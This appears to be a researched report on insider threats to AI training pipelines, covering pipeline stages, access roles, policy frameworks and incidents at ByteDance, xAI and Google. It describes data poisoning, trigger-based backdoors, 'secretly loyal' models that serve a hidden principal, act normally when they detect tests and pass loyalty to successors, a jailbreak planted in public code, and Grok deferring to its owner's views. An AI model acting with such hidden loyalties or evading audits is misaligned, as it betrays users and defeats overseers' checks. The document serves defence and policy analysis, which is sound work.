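# Insider threats to the integrity of AI training data

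## Training data pipelines and the people who can change them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns its behaviour from web pages, code, academic papers and worked examples that a developer gathers and prepares. This material is called training data, and the steps that collect, filter, label, generate, store and mix it make up the training data pipeline. Engineers, researchers, contractors and managers can read or change the data at various points in the pipeline because their jobs require it. This legitimate access creates insider threats, because someone who has it could copy the data or alter it so that the finished model behaves in a way the developer did not intend and does not know about.

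### Integrity, poisoning and backdoors

Information security protects the integrity, confidentiality and availability of data. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *information security* reproduces the definitions of all three in federal law. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". For example, a company might train a cookery assistant on its own recipes. If a rival obtains the recipes, the company has lost confidentiality, and if its server crashes for a day, it has lost availability. If somebody changes "teaspoon" to "tablespoon" wherever salt appears, the data has lost its integrity, even though nothing has leaked and the server is still running.

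In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply the term "integrity" to the trained model and the computing infrastructure as well as the data, and they consider it neglected compared with availability and confidentiality. Companies have a strong incentive to prevent outages because outages cost them revenue. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for defending against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but there is no equivalent for tampering.

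Data poisoning is deliberately adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. For example, someone might add invented recipes to a cooking assistant's training data so that it puts cinnamon in every pancake. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an assistant replying in rhyme only when a request mentions Tuesday. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but it can also just make a model worse, so *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists it under violations of availability as well as integrity. Exfiltration is copying data out of an organisation without permission, as when an employee emails unpublished recipes to a private account. It breaches confidentiality but not integrity.

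### From web crawl to finished model

Most developers disclose little about their pipelines. Islam and Zaman (*What Carries Forward?*, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. The 27 releases that offered downloadable weights but little else met about five criteria on average. Most of these gave the size of their dataset, but none adequately disclosed which subject areas it covered. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, met 17 criteria. Its makers published the data, the code and the intermediate versions, so it is the best available example, though commercial pipelines may well differ.

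Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses mostly text and code from the internet. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected 238 million academic PDFs with their own crawler. Anyone who can publish a web page can, in principle, add to the dataset at this stage.

Next, filtering software stripped out the page formatting and dropped sites on a blocklist, documents of the wrong length, spam, repetitive text and anything not in English. That cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion. Rules like these remove junk, but they do not test whether a statement is true or why somebody wrote it.

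Deduplication then removed exact copies, near copies and repeated passages, leaving 9.7 billion documents. This step weakens one crude form of poisoning, in which an attacker plants many copies of the same page, because it keeps only one of them.

The team next sorted the surviving web text into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. The program that assigned the grades was trained on samples of good and poor text, so whoever picks such samples influences how billions of documents are graded without editing any of them. Human annotators similarly influenced the PDF collection. They helped decide which types of document were unfit for public circulation, and an automated filter that applied those categories removed 4.9% of the collection.

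Mixing determines how much of the training data comes from each source. Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models on different mixtures, used their scores to predict which mixture would work best, and drew about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from a pool of 9.3 trillion. Good documents could appear more than once. In one example, they drop the lowest-graded 40% of the text and include the top 5% seven times, so a poisoned page with a high grade would also be repeated.

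The team followed the main run with a shorter one on 100 billion selected tokens, more than half of which were synthetic, meaning generated by AI models or other software. They tested candidate datasets in small training runs and then ran five rounds of full-size trials. These trials measured performance on benchmarks, so an alteration that didn't change the scores would have passed them.

Post-training comes later and uses smaller, mostly private datasets to shape how the model behaves. These commonly include demonstrations (a request with a good answer), preference labels (two answers with the better one marked) and tasks that the model attempts for a score. At many companies, people write the demonstrations and apply the labels. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, observe that these workers tend to be poorly paid and employed through the gig economy. For Olmo 3, AI models wrote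 many of the demonstrations. When a model writes them, the person who writes its instructions has more influence than any single annotator, because one sentence in those instructions can affect a whole batch of examples. For the scored tasks, the sensitive component is the grader, the program or model that determines what counts as success.

### Who can read and change the data

Ettinger and colleagues document the steps in the pipeline but not the permissions each one requires. The nearest thing to an account of access is OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security foundation. It recommends separate areas for collecting and preparing data, for training, and for building applications, with different access rights in each. For example, an application engineer may need to read the training data but not change it. The access described below is what each job would ordinarily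 need, and a careless company will grant more.

| Role | Can read | Can alter | Checks still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl engineer | Raw pages and files | The list of sites to visit; the raw files | All filters, deduplication, mixing trials |
| Data engineer | Everything from raw text to the finished pool | Filter rules, quality grades, the filtered text | Mixing trials, benchmark tests |
| Pre-training researcher | The pool and the final mixture | Proportions, repeats, late additions | Benchmark tests |
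| Annotator | The items assigned to them | Their own answers and labels | Usually spot checks and comparison with other annotators |
| Post-training researcher | Demonstrations, labels, tasks | All of these, plus graders and instructions for generating data | Tests of the finished model |
| Storage administrator | Any stored file, unless encryption prevents it | Any stored file, at any stage | Only the steps that come after that file |
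| Executive | Whatever they ask for | Rules, staffing, exceptions to the rules | Colleagues willing to refuse |

Annotators are the largest group of people who can change training data, and their access is the most limited. A storage administrator who knows nothing about machine learning may still be able to replace the final data mixture an hour before training starts. OWASP recommends encryption, access logs and integrity checks for stored data, which would make such a swap harder to carry out or easier to notice.

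Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, while junior engineers work with the data and the weights every day under far less scrutiny. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations in high-stakes settings should treat AI models with authorised access as potential insiders too.

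### Malicious, careless and coerced insiders

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had "authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, including contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who left years ago. NIST's glossary includes a narrower sense, in which an insider is someone with authorised access who uses it "in a way not approved by those who granted the authorization". Martin and Mercer record that Britain's authority for personnel security switched from a narrow definition to a broad one in 2023, and they complain that the new definition makes literally everyone an insider. For training data, the practical definition is a person with legitimate access, whatever their intentions, because a company can list who has access but not who means harm.

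*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievance, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state among the motives of malicious insiders, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds financial pressure. CISA divides careless insiders, who mean no harm, into those who are negligent and those who have accidents. Negligent insiders know the rule and ignore it, as when an engineer loads an unvetted dataset to meet a deadline. An example of an accident is overwriting the filtered file with the raw one by mistake.

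CISA has no separate category for coerced insiders, who act under threat. Its closest category is the collusive insider, who works with someone outside the organization. Practitioners do make the distinction. For example, Aviv Nahum, head of the security company Above Security, told SecureWorld (*Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, 2026) that an insider may be "compromised, coerced, or completely unaware that they are helping an attacker".

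An outsider who uses stolen credentials is not an insider, although the access log will show an employee's name. Fraudulent hires are harder to classify. *AI Security Priorities* describes applicants who use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs. The employer willingly gives them genuine accounts, so they are insiders by access, even though they are not the people it believes it hired.

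It is unclear how far official US guidance covers poisoning by any of these people. CISA revised its general guide to insider threats in September 2026. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the new section on AI warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. But Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes the AI material as covering the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, and SecureWorld calls it narrow. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that even leading developers have acknowledged that their present defences cannot stop sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state intelligence service.

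### The insider's two advantages

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that insiders in general don't need the elaborate intrusion an outsider would, because they already have legitimate access. In a training pipeline, that access can let an insider write data after the filters have run and know what the filters catch.

The Olmo 3 figures show how hard it is for an outsider to get text into training data. Of the 252.6 billion web documents in the initial pool, 3.15 billion, about one in eighty, contributed to the final mixture. A carefully written page would have better odds, since so many of the discarded documents were duplicates or in other languages, but its author cannot see whether it got through. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of poisoning "spray and pray". It sometimes works. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator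 placed text in public code repositories, that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and that users could then get around the model's safety restrictions.

An insider who can write to the mixture after the last filter does not face those odds. The same holds for private post-training data, which Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet less strictly than web text, though they offer no measurements. They also treat insider access as a requirement for poisoning post-training data, but concede in a footnote that this is a little too strong. Some of the data is public, and users can influence some of the rest by rating a chatbot's answers.

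The second advantage, knowing how the data is filtered, depends on secrecy. An insider at a company that keeps its filters private can study them and shape an example to pass, while an outsider has to guess. Olmo 3's filters are public, so an insider at the Allen Institute gains little from knowing them, and their advantage is almost entirely write access. At a secretive company, knowledge alone can be enough. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional 2028 scenario in which foreign operatives use engineers' stolen credentials to learn how a developer filters its data, then plant suitable text in public repositories without altering any internal files. Read access to the filtering code is therefore worth guarding too, even when it doesn't include write access.

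### Why the finished model does not show the change

A software company that suspects tampering can compare today's code with last week's. If it keeps proper records, the comparison shows which line changed, when, and from whose account. A reviewer can then read the line and usually work out what it does.

A trained model cannot be read in a comparable way. The larger Olmo 3 model is a file of 32 billion numbers. During pre-training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, measures the error in its prediction of each next token, and adjusts the numbers to reduce that error. Each example changes a great many of the numbers slightly, and later examples change them again. By the end, an enormous amount of text has influenced every number, and nothing in the file shows which document contributed what. Training a second model on clean data would be expensive (the 32-billion-parameter Olmo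 3 took about 47 days before post-training, mostly on 1,024 processors), and comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the poison, because a small difference in the data changes numbers throughout the file.

Crude changes to a model's weights are easier to detect than poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne note that setting some weights to zero leaves obvious gaps, and that adding random noise causes a sudden rise in error compared with the versions developers save during training. A poisoned example changes the weights through ordinary training, so it need not produce either sign.

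Testing the model's answers can reveal tampering only if testers think to ask the right questions. A trigger made of three words in a specific order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has 125 trillion possible forms, and the testers do not know that it is three words long or even that it consists of words. The altered examples may still be readable in the dataset if the developer kept the exact data, but somebody would have to find what may be only a few hundred documents among several billion.

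## Three views of the insider danger to training data

People who write about insider threats at AI companies generally accept that an insider could corrupt a model through its training data, but they disagree about what a developer should do first. Some treat the data as another sensitive asset that established methods of managing insiders already cover. Others think that hidden changes to a model differ enough from ordinary sabotage to need their own defences. RAND's researchers have given priority to theft. Companies don't have the money or patience to follow all of this advice, so they have to choose which staff to restrict, which files to guard and what to check.

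### Training data as one more sensitive asset

Few people argue for this position explicitly. It is implicit in general guidance on insiders, whose writers had organisations of every kind in mind.

On this view, an insider who corrupts a dataset takes much the same steps as one who alters a payroll: getting permission to open a file, changing it, and keeping colleagues from noticing. A company can interfere with each step without knowing how models learn. If every edit to the final data mixture needs a colleague's approval, it matters less whether a blocked edit would have planted a backdoor or just broken the formatting.

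This approach also draws on a long record of incidents. Since 2001 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has collected more than 3,000 insider incidents, all of which ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. They include theft of intellectual property, sabotage of computer systems, fraud, espionage, accidents and workplace violence. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) used them for the seventh edition of the institute's *Common Sense Guide* and changed its title from *Mitigating Insider Threats* to *Managing Insider Risk*.

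The new title reflects a change of approach. Gardner and colleagues assume that no organisation can afford to prevent every incident, so an organisation should estimate how likely each kind is and how much damage it would do, and spend accordingly. An AI developer would have to weigh spending on poisoning against spending on theft, fraud and simple mistakes.

The guide contains 22 practices. The first is to identify critical assets, which for a developer would include datasets, filtering code and the graders used in post-training. Others include least privilege (giving each person only the access their work requires), separation of duties (dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone), control over changes to systems, secure backups and a procedure for when people leave. The guide also advises managers to respond to disruptive behaviour, reduce stress and give people reasons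 to want the organisation to succeed. Gardner and colleagues report less misbehaviour where employees feel supported.

In a training pipeline, these practices might mean that annotators see only the items assigned to them and that the engineer who writes a filter cannot approve its output. If someone edited a finished dataset at two in the morning on a team where nobody normally works at night, a colleague would ask why.

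The 3,000 incidents include only cases that somebody discovered and took to court, and a successful poisoning may never be discovered. The collection is therefore better evidence about how insiders steal and destroy things than about how often they tamper.

Official guidance takes a similar approach. CISA's general guide to insider threats recommends a standing programme in which security, legal and personnel staff work together to detect worrying behaviour, assess it and decide how to respond. NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use, includes least privilege, separation of duties and an insider threat programme. It also includes "dual authorization", under which a change takes effect only after a second authorised person has approved it.

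NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general and is adapting it to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls adjusted for a particular use. This work was at an early stage in January 2026, when NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline as a draft. The draft covered organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI rather than the companies that build large language models. NIST (2025) proposes connecting the catalogue to NIST's existing advice for AI developers, but only if resources allow.

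The official document closest to the subject is CISA's *AI Data Security*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the US National Security Agency released it on 22 May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) says the document covers three main risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives. The agencies recommend recording where data came from, digitally signing approved versions and checking stored files for changes, all of which would be familiar to someone who protects medical records.

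AI companies have adopted the same vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an industry body of leading developers, recommends least privilege, separation of duties and "quorum-based access", in which two or more administrators must cooperate on security-critical tasks. It also recommends monitoring and logging what users do and training staff to watch for insider threats. But the brief is mainly about theft, loss and misuse. It mentions tampering only as a reason to keep backups, which help in that case only if the company knows which copy is clean.

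California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This plainly covers an engineer who edits a weights file, but it may not cover one who changes the weights indirectly by editing the training data, because the clause names only the weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to defining which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and to running background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights.

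### Hidden changes as a danger of their own

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend insider threat programmes, restricted access and approval by several people for changes to datasets. But they consider these measures insufficient, because prevention sometimes fails and a developer then needs some way to discover that its model has changed or to limit what the model can do. They therefore add three layers: auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and AI control, which means running the model under monitoring and restrictions on the assumption that someone may have compromised it.

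One view divides attacks by what the altered model does. Sabotage makes a model worse, for instance slower or less intelligent, and ordinary performance tests would usually reveal it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. Its mildest form is a consistent political bias, which testers can find by asking about politics often enough. A basic backdoor is harder to find because it stays inactive until a trigger appears. A model with a "sophisticated secret loyalty" needs no trigger and works out for itself how to help the attacker.

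Suppose a flour company bribes an engineer at a firm that makes an AI cooking assistant. A sabotaged assistant would give baking instructions that burn the bread. A biased one would praise the company's flour in every answer, and a backdoored one would do so only when a request mentioned sourdough. A secretly loyal assistant might steer people towards recipes that use a lot of flour, discourage them from buying rice, and behave normally whenever it detected signs of a test.

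According to Banerjee and Aarne, a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and the same poisoning method could produce either. This implies that an insider could do more harm each year without becoming more skilled. In early 2026, they thought models still lacked the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme for somebody else, but might acquire them soon.

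*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this danger distinct and neglected. A summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, gives the fullest definition. A model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and the people who run, check and use it have not been told. The actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company, an executive or anyone else with the means and motive.

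The summary describes secret loyalties along two dimensions. One is how often the loyalty is active, from only when a password is given to in every conversation. The other is how much the model decides for itself, from taking one fixed action to doing whatever would best serve the principal. This makes the term broader than in Banerjee and Aarne's report. A backdoor that inserts a specific flaw into code to benefit one government counts as a narrow secret loyalty, and researchers have already built narrow ones. Nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce the broad kind.

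The closest thing to a real example came in July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The episode shows what favouring a principal could look like in a widely used product, but not that anyone planted the behaviour.

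Banerjee and Aarne expect private post-training data to be more vulnerable than web text, both because insiders can write to it directly and because it offers much finer control over a model's behaviour. Text scattered across the internet might be enough to teach a model to respond to a trigger, but they doubt that such an indirect method could produce a sophisticated loyalty, which may require exact changes to behaviour. If an insider used crude examples, the trigger would appear in plain text, where a reviewer might spot it. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about newer methods that hide the intended behaviour in ordinary-looking data.

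They also use arithmetic to explain why filters are not enough. Researchers at Anthropic had planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an outsider has to supply a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens. That is still only about three in every million tokens of a 100-trillion-token dataset. The calculation assumes that the 250 documents would work on a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment. If so, an insider who can write to the dataset after the filter has run needs only the original 250.

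Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as "moderately likely", because the prospect of prison deters some people with access. The categories overlap, since a state can recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals on the grounds that stealing weights or demanding a ransom pays better. They attach no probabilities to these judgements.

The most alarming scenarios come from *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough Forethought research note by Tom Davidson. Davidson thinks poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model that builds the next model could pass on its loyalty, until every advanced system at the company served the same person or group. He also considers a model that becomes loyal only when given a password, and one whose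 password merely removes its safety restrictions. The last is less frightening but probably harder to defend against, since an insider could use the unrestricted model to help insert a loyalty into its successor.

Davidson describes three levels of protection. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another, audits the trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that went into training. Plan B omits the record. Plan C includes only the audits, and Davidson suspected in January 2026 that this was what frontier companies had. If so, an insider would hardly need to poison anything, because replacing the deployed model with a secretly loyal copy would be easier. This concedes a lot to established security practice, since controlling who can replace a file is an ordinary security problem. Until a company solves it, better methods of finding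 poisoned data will not help much.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a follow-up to Banerjee and Aarne's report, is more hopeful. Its author thinks secret loyalties will be easier to defend against than bad goals that models develop by accident, partly because each secret loyalty has a culprit the company can identify and remove. The same person is unlikely to have compromised every developer, so a customer could have models from several companies check one another's work. This would be less useful if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, which the author thinks is more likely than not.

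### Theft first

RAND's case in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) begins with how much an attacker gains from a single theft. The report treats the weights as the product of everything expensive in AI development, including processors, data and research. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of all that, can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and can ignore the developer's restrictions. The developer cannot make the weights secret again. By RAND's count, this had already happened to at least one leading model, and perhaps to a second.

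Poisoning is easier to reverse than theft, if someone finds it. The developer can withdraw the model and train another, although this is expensive and does not undo harm already done. RAND does not make this comparison, but it is probably the best argument for putting theft first.

Weights are also more practical to protect than a model's design or its training data. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so copying them is slow and fairly conspicuous. Most staff never need to read the whole file and can work through an interface that makes copying difficult. An engineer can remember a model's design, however. RAND points out that developers often take training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they have less exclusive control over it.

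That is a good reason not to spend heavily on keeping web text secret, but it has little bearing on tampering. Someone can still alter the company's downloaded copy of a page that anyone can read online. RAND calls protecting a model's integrity important but outside the report's scope, and it omits poisoning from its list of 38 attack methods because poisoning is less likely to help someone steal weights.

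RAND interviewed 32 experts, who generally agreed that people inside an organisation were a significant source of risk. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI models.

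| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approximate resources | Examples of measures for staff in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Few beyond ordinary passwords and access rules |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
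| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Screening of new staff, behavioural monitoring, formal compartments |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Two people present for the most sensitive access, compulsory holidays, travel rules |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

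A company at level 2 may be well defended against hackers and still have no serious protection against its own employees. Level 3 is the first that should stop a disgruntled researcher. An employee planted by a foreign state is harder to stop. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on strict compartments to limit such a person to one area of work, but they concede that detecting planted employees remains difficult. Even for level 5, they say only that a company "could plausibly" claim it would stop most such operations.

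The 2026 report concerns "algorithmic insights", such as new model designs and more efficient training methods. It gives an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because of such improvements. An insight may be only a few sentences long, so an employee could give it away over dinner. The 20 experts consulted for the report consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious kind of threat. The term covers bribery, extortion, careless talk and planted staff.

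This definition excludes raw datasets but includes new methods of cleaning and selecting data. RAND therefore wants to protect some of the same secrets as Banerjee and Aarne, but for different reasons. RAND worries that a competitor will use a filtering method, while Banerjee and Aarne worry that an attacker will learn to evade it.

In the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list poisoning as a means of theft. An attacker poisons training data so that the deployed model collects or gives away confidential techniques when triggered. A company therefore can't entirely postpone protecting the integrity of its training data until it has dealt with theft.

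Protection of this kind is expensive. Level 3 begins to interfere with ordinary work, and levels 4 and 5 could mean isolated buildings, restrictions on foreign travel and government help. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits would justify the disruption, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to the companies.

### Where the views part

The record of what insiders have done is important to RAND's case because its 2024 report generally listed a method of attack only if RAND found a real example or if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to appear. A history in which AI company employees copy files and take them to competitors would support RAND's priorities. Banerjee and Aarne's main real example of poisoning, the public text that reached DeepSeek R1, was the work of an outsider. However, thefts are easier to discover than poisoning, since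 a stolen design may turn up in a competitor's product, while a poisoned model may look like any other.

Estimates of what one insider could achieve depend on the insider's goal. A few hundred documents may be enough to create a simple backdoor. Training a model to pursue someone's interests intelligently is much harder, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that a lone researcher probably could not do it without substantial help from AI. It also predicts that attackers will wait until AI systems can do most of the work, and recommends monitoring the instructions staff give those systems. An insider who only wanted a model to write insecure code would have no reason to wait for more capable AI.

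Even people who consider poisoning a separate danger disagree about detection. Davidson wrote in January 2026 that audits of a model's outputs could probably catch a secret loyalty, whereas the conference paper reports that narrow loyalties can already evade such audits. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests testing for loyalty to particular people and organisations by name. It estimates that about 25 principals are worth checking first, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. Such a list makes the search manageable, but a loyalty that depends on an unknown password could still pass every test.

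It is also unclear how well the usual controls would work for training data. Two-person approval works when the second person can recognise a bad change. A colleague can read ten lines of altered code, but someone asked to approve 100,000 training examples will probably read only a handful. Approval is therefore a weaker check than it appears, though it might still deter an insider and it records who was responsible.

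Measures against theft can even make tampering harder to notice. Dividing the pipeline into compartments limits what any one person can steal, but it also leaves few people who see the whole pipeline and could notice that something is wrong with it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend separating the teams that work on different filters, but they acknowledge that this could produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few researchers who understand the whole system.

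Finally, the rules do not bind everyone equally. RAND's levels and the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations are advice, and SP 800-53 is compulsory mainly for federal agencies and organisations that handle their data. Executives can often override a company's own rules, so *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that developers verify every request for access to the training pipeline, including requests from executives. Criminal law may not make up for these weaknesses. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether that law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them.

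## What employees of AI companies have done so far

The best-documented misconduct by employees of AI companies involves stolen documents, edited instructions, alleged sabotage of training code and a hidden recorder. None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an employee poisoning the training data of a model that customers or the public use. If a confirmed case exists, it is not well known.

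A jury has convicted only one of the people accused below, a former Google engineer. Most of the other accounts come from a company or a prosecutor, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

| Case | What the person changed or took | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Documents about AI chips and data-centre software | Convicted in January 2026 |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Allegedly, the code of an internal training project | Civil suit; the intern denies it |
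| xAI, February and May 2025 | The written instructions given to the chatbot Grok | No reported case |
| xAI, July 2025 | Allegedly, confidential files about Grok | Civil suit |
| Poison Fountain, from January 2026 | Faulty code offered to web crawlers | No reported case |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Allegedly, recordings of private meetings | One criminal charge |

### Alleged sabotage at ByteDance

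ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accuses a former doctoral intern of tampering with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024. According to TechNode, the project belonged to the company's commercialisation technology team, and ByteDance says the intern was unhappy with how it allocated resources (presumably processors). The intern has repeatedly denied involvement.

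ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and told the intern's university, but confirmed the dismissal publicly only in October, after a story spread on Chinese social media. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, describes posts claiming that a trainee had inserted malicious code into a cluster of processors and caused up to $10 million in damage. Some added that the trainee had sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars, involving 8,000 processors, "seriously exaggerated", and said the tampering had not affected its large models, commercial projects or online business.

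In November ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a district court in Beijing accepted the case. Chinese companies often sue employees, but Insurance Journal (2024) calls it unusual to sue an intern, or to ask for so much. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. If so, those losses were about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million. There appears to be no English-language report of a judgment, though Chinese outlets may have covered one.

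ByteDance alleges that the intern changed code, not data. The case still matters for data because training code usually determines which files a model is trained on and in what order. Someone who could rewrite that code for two months could probably have made it load different files. ByteDance does not seem to have explained how it caught the tampering, so it is hard to know whether it would have noticed a subtler change.

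### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI has twice blamed an unauthorised change for strange political behaviour by Grok. Both changes were to the system prompt, the written instructions that a company's software places before every conversation. Neither altered any training data, and the model's weights stayed the same.

In February 2025, users reading Grok's displayed reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder wrote on X that an employee had added it because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm the change. xAI removed the instruction after users complained.

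In May, Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that somebody had modified Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it respond in a particular way on a political topic, circumventing the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person, give a motive or state outright that an employee was responsible, but it promised extra checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts and announced a 24-hour monitoring team.

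These are probably the closest known cases to an insider secretly changing how a production model behaves. The May incident also points to a risk for datasets, since a review requirement achieves little if someone can save a change without review.

But a prompt is much easier to change than a model's training, because it is a short text and an edit takes effect immediately. Someone who poisons training data has to wait for the next training run and cannot be sure the poison will work. An employee who wants a chatbot to express an opinion this week therefore has little reason to poison the training data. The prompt is also easier to repair, because the company can find the offending sentence and delete it.

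### Theft from Google and xAI

Linwei Ding, the convicted engineer, joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains AI models. His job gave him access to documents about the company's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied text from the files into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

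Prosecutors alleged that Ding wanted to use the material in business. When the Department of Justice announced the charges in March 2024, it said that he had secretly affiliated himself with Chinese AI companies, including one he had founded. That company circulated a document proposing to replicate and improve on Google's computing platform.

Google noticed another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only when it searched his network history, after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. By then, more than a year and a half had passed since the first upload. The company also checked its security footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding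 was in China.

*Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024) announced four counts of trade-secret theft against Ding, and prosecutors later added more. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. *US feds say trade secrets with security implications stolen, accessed from Iran* (Ritti, 2026) mentions the conviction but no sentence. The maximum is 10 years for each theft count and 15 for each espionage count. The trade secrets concerned the equipment and software used to train models, not the training data.

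xAI's suit against one of its former engineers describes a much faster theft. In a complaint filed in August 2025, the company alleged that the engineer, who had helped to develop and train Grok, copied confidential files from a work laptop in July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. The engineer had also sold about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI said that it discovered the copying in August through a review of its security logs, and that the engineer then admitted in writing to taking files and trying to hide it. It did not put a precise figure on the damage but said that the information could save a competitor billions of dollars in research.

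In early September a federal judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The judge issued the order to prevent harm while the case continued, and did not find that the engineer had stolen anything. The complaint was mainly about the technology behind Grok, and public accounts of it do not single out training data.

Another Google case shows how an insider can avoid leaving a record on the company's network, although it was unrelated to AI training. In February 2026 prosecutors charged two former Google engineers and the husband of one of them with 14 counts of conspiracy, trade-secret theft and destroying evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) identifies the secrets as designs for the processor in Google's Pixel phones. The Department of Justice alleges that the married couple photographed hundreds of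 computer screens over several months. A system that monitors uploads would not detect a photograph. This method would work for a chip design or a page of filtering rules, but not for a dataset of several billion documents.

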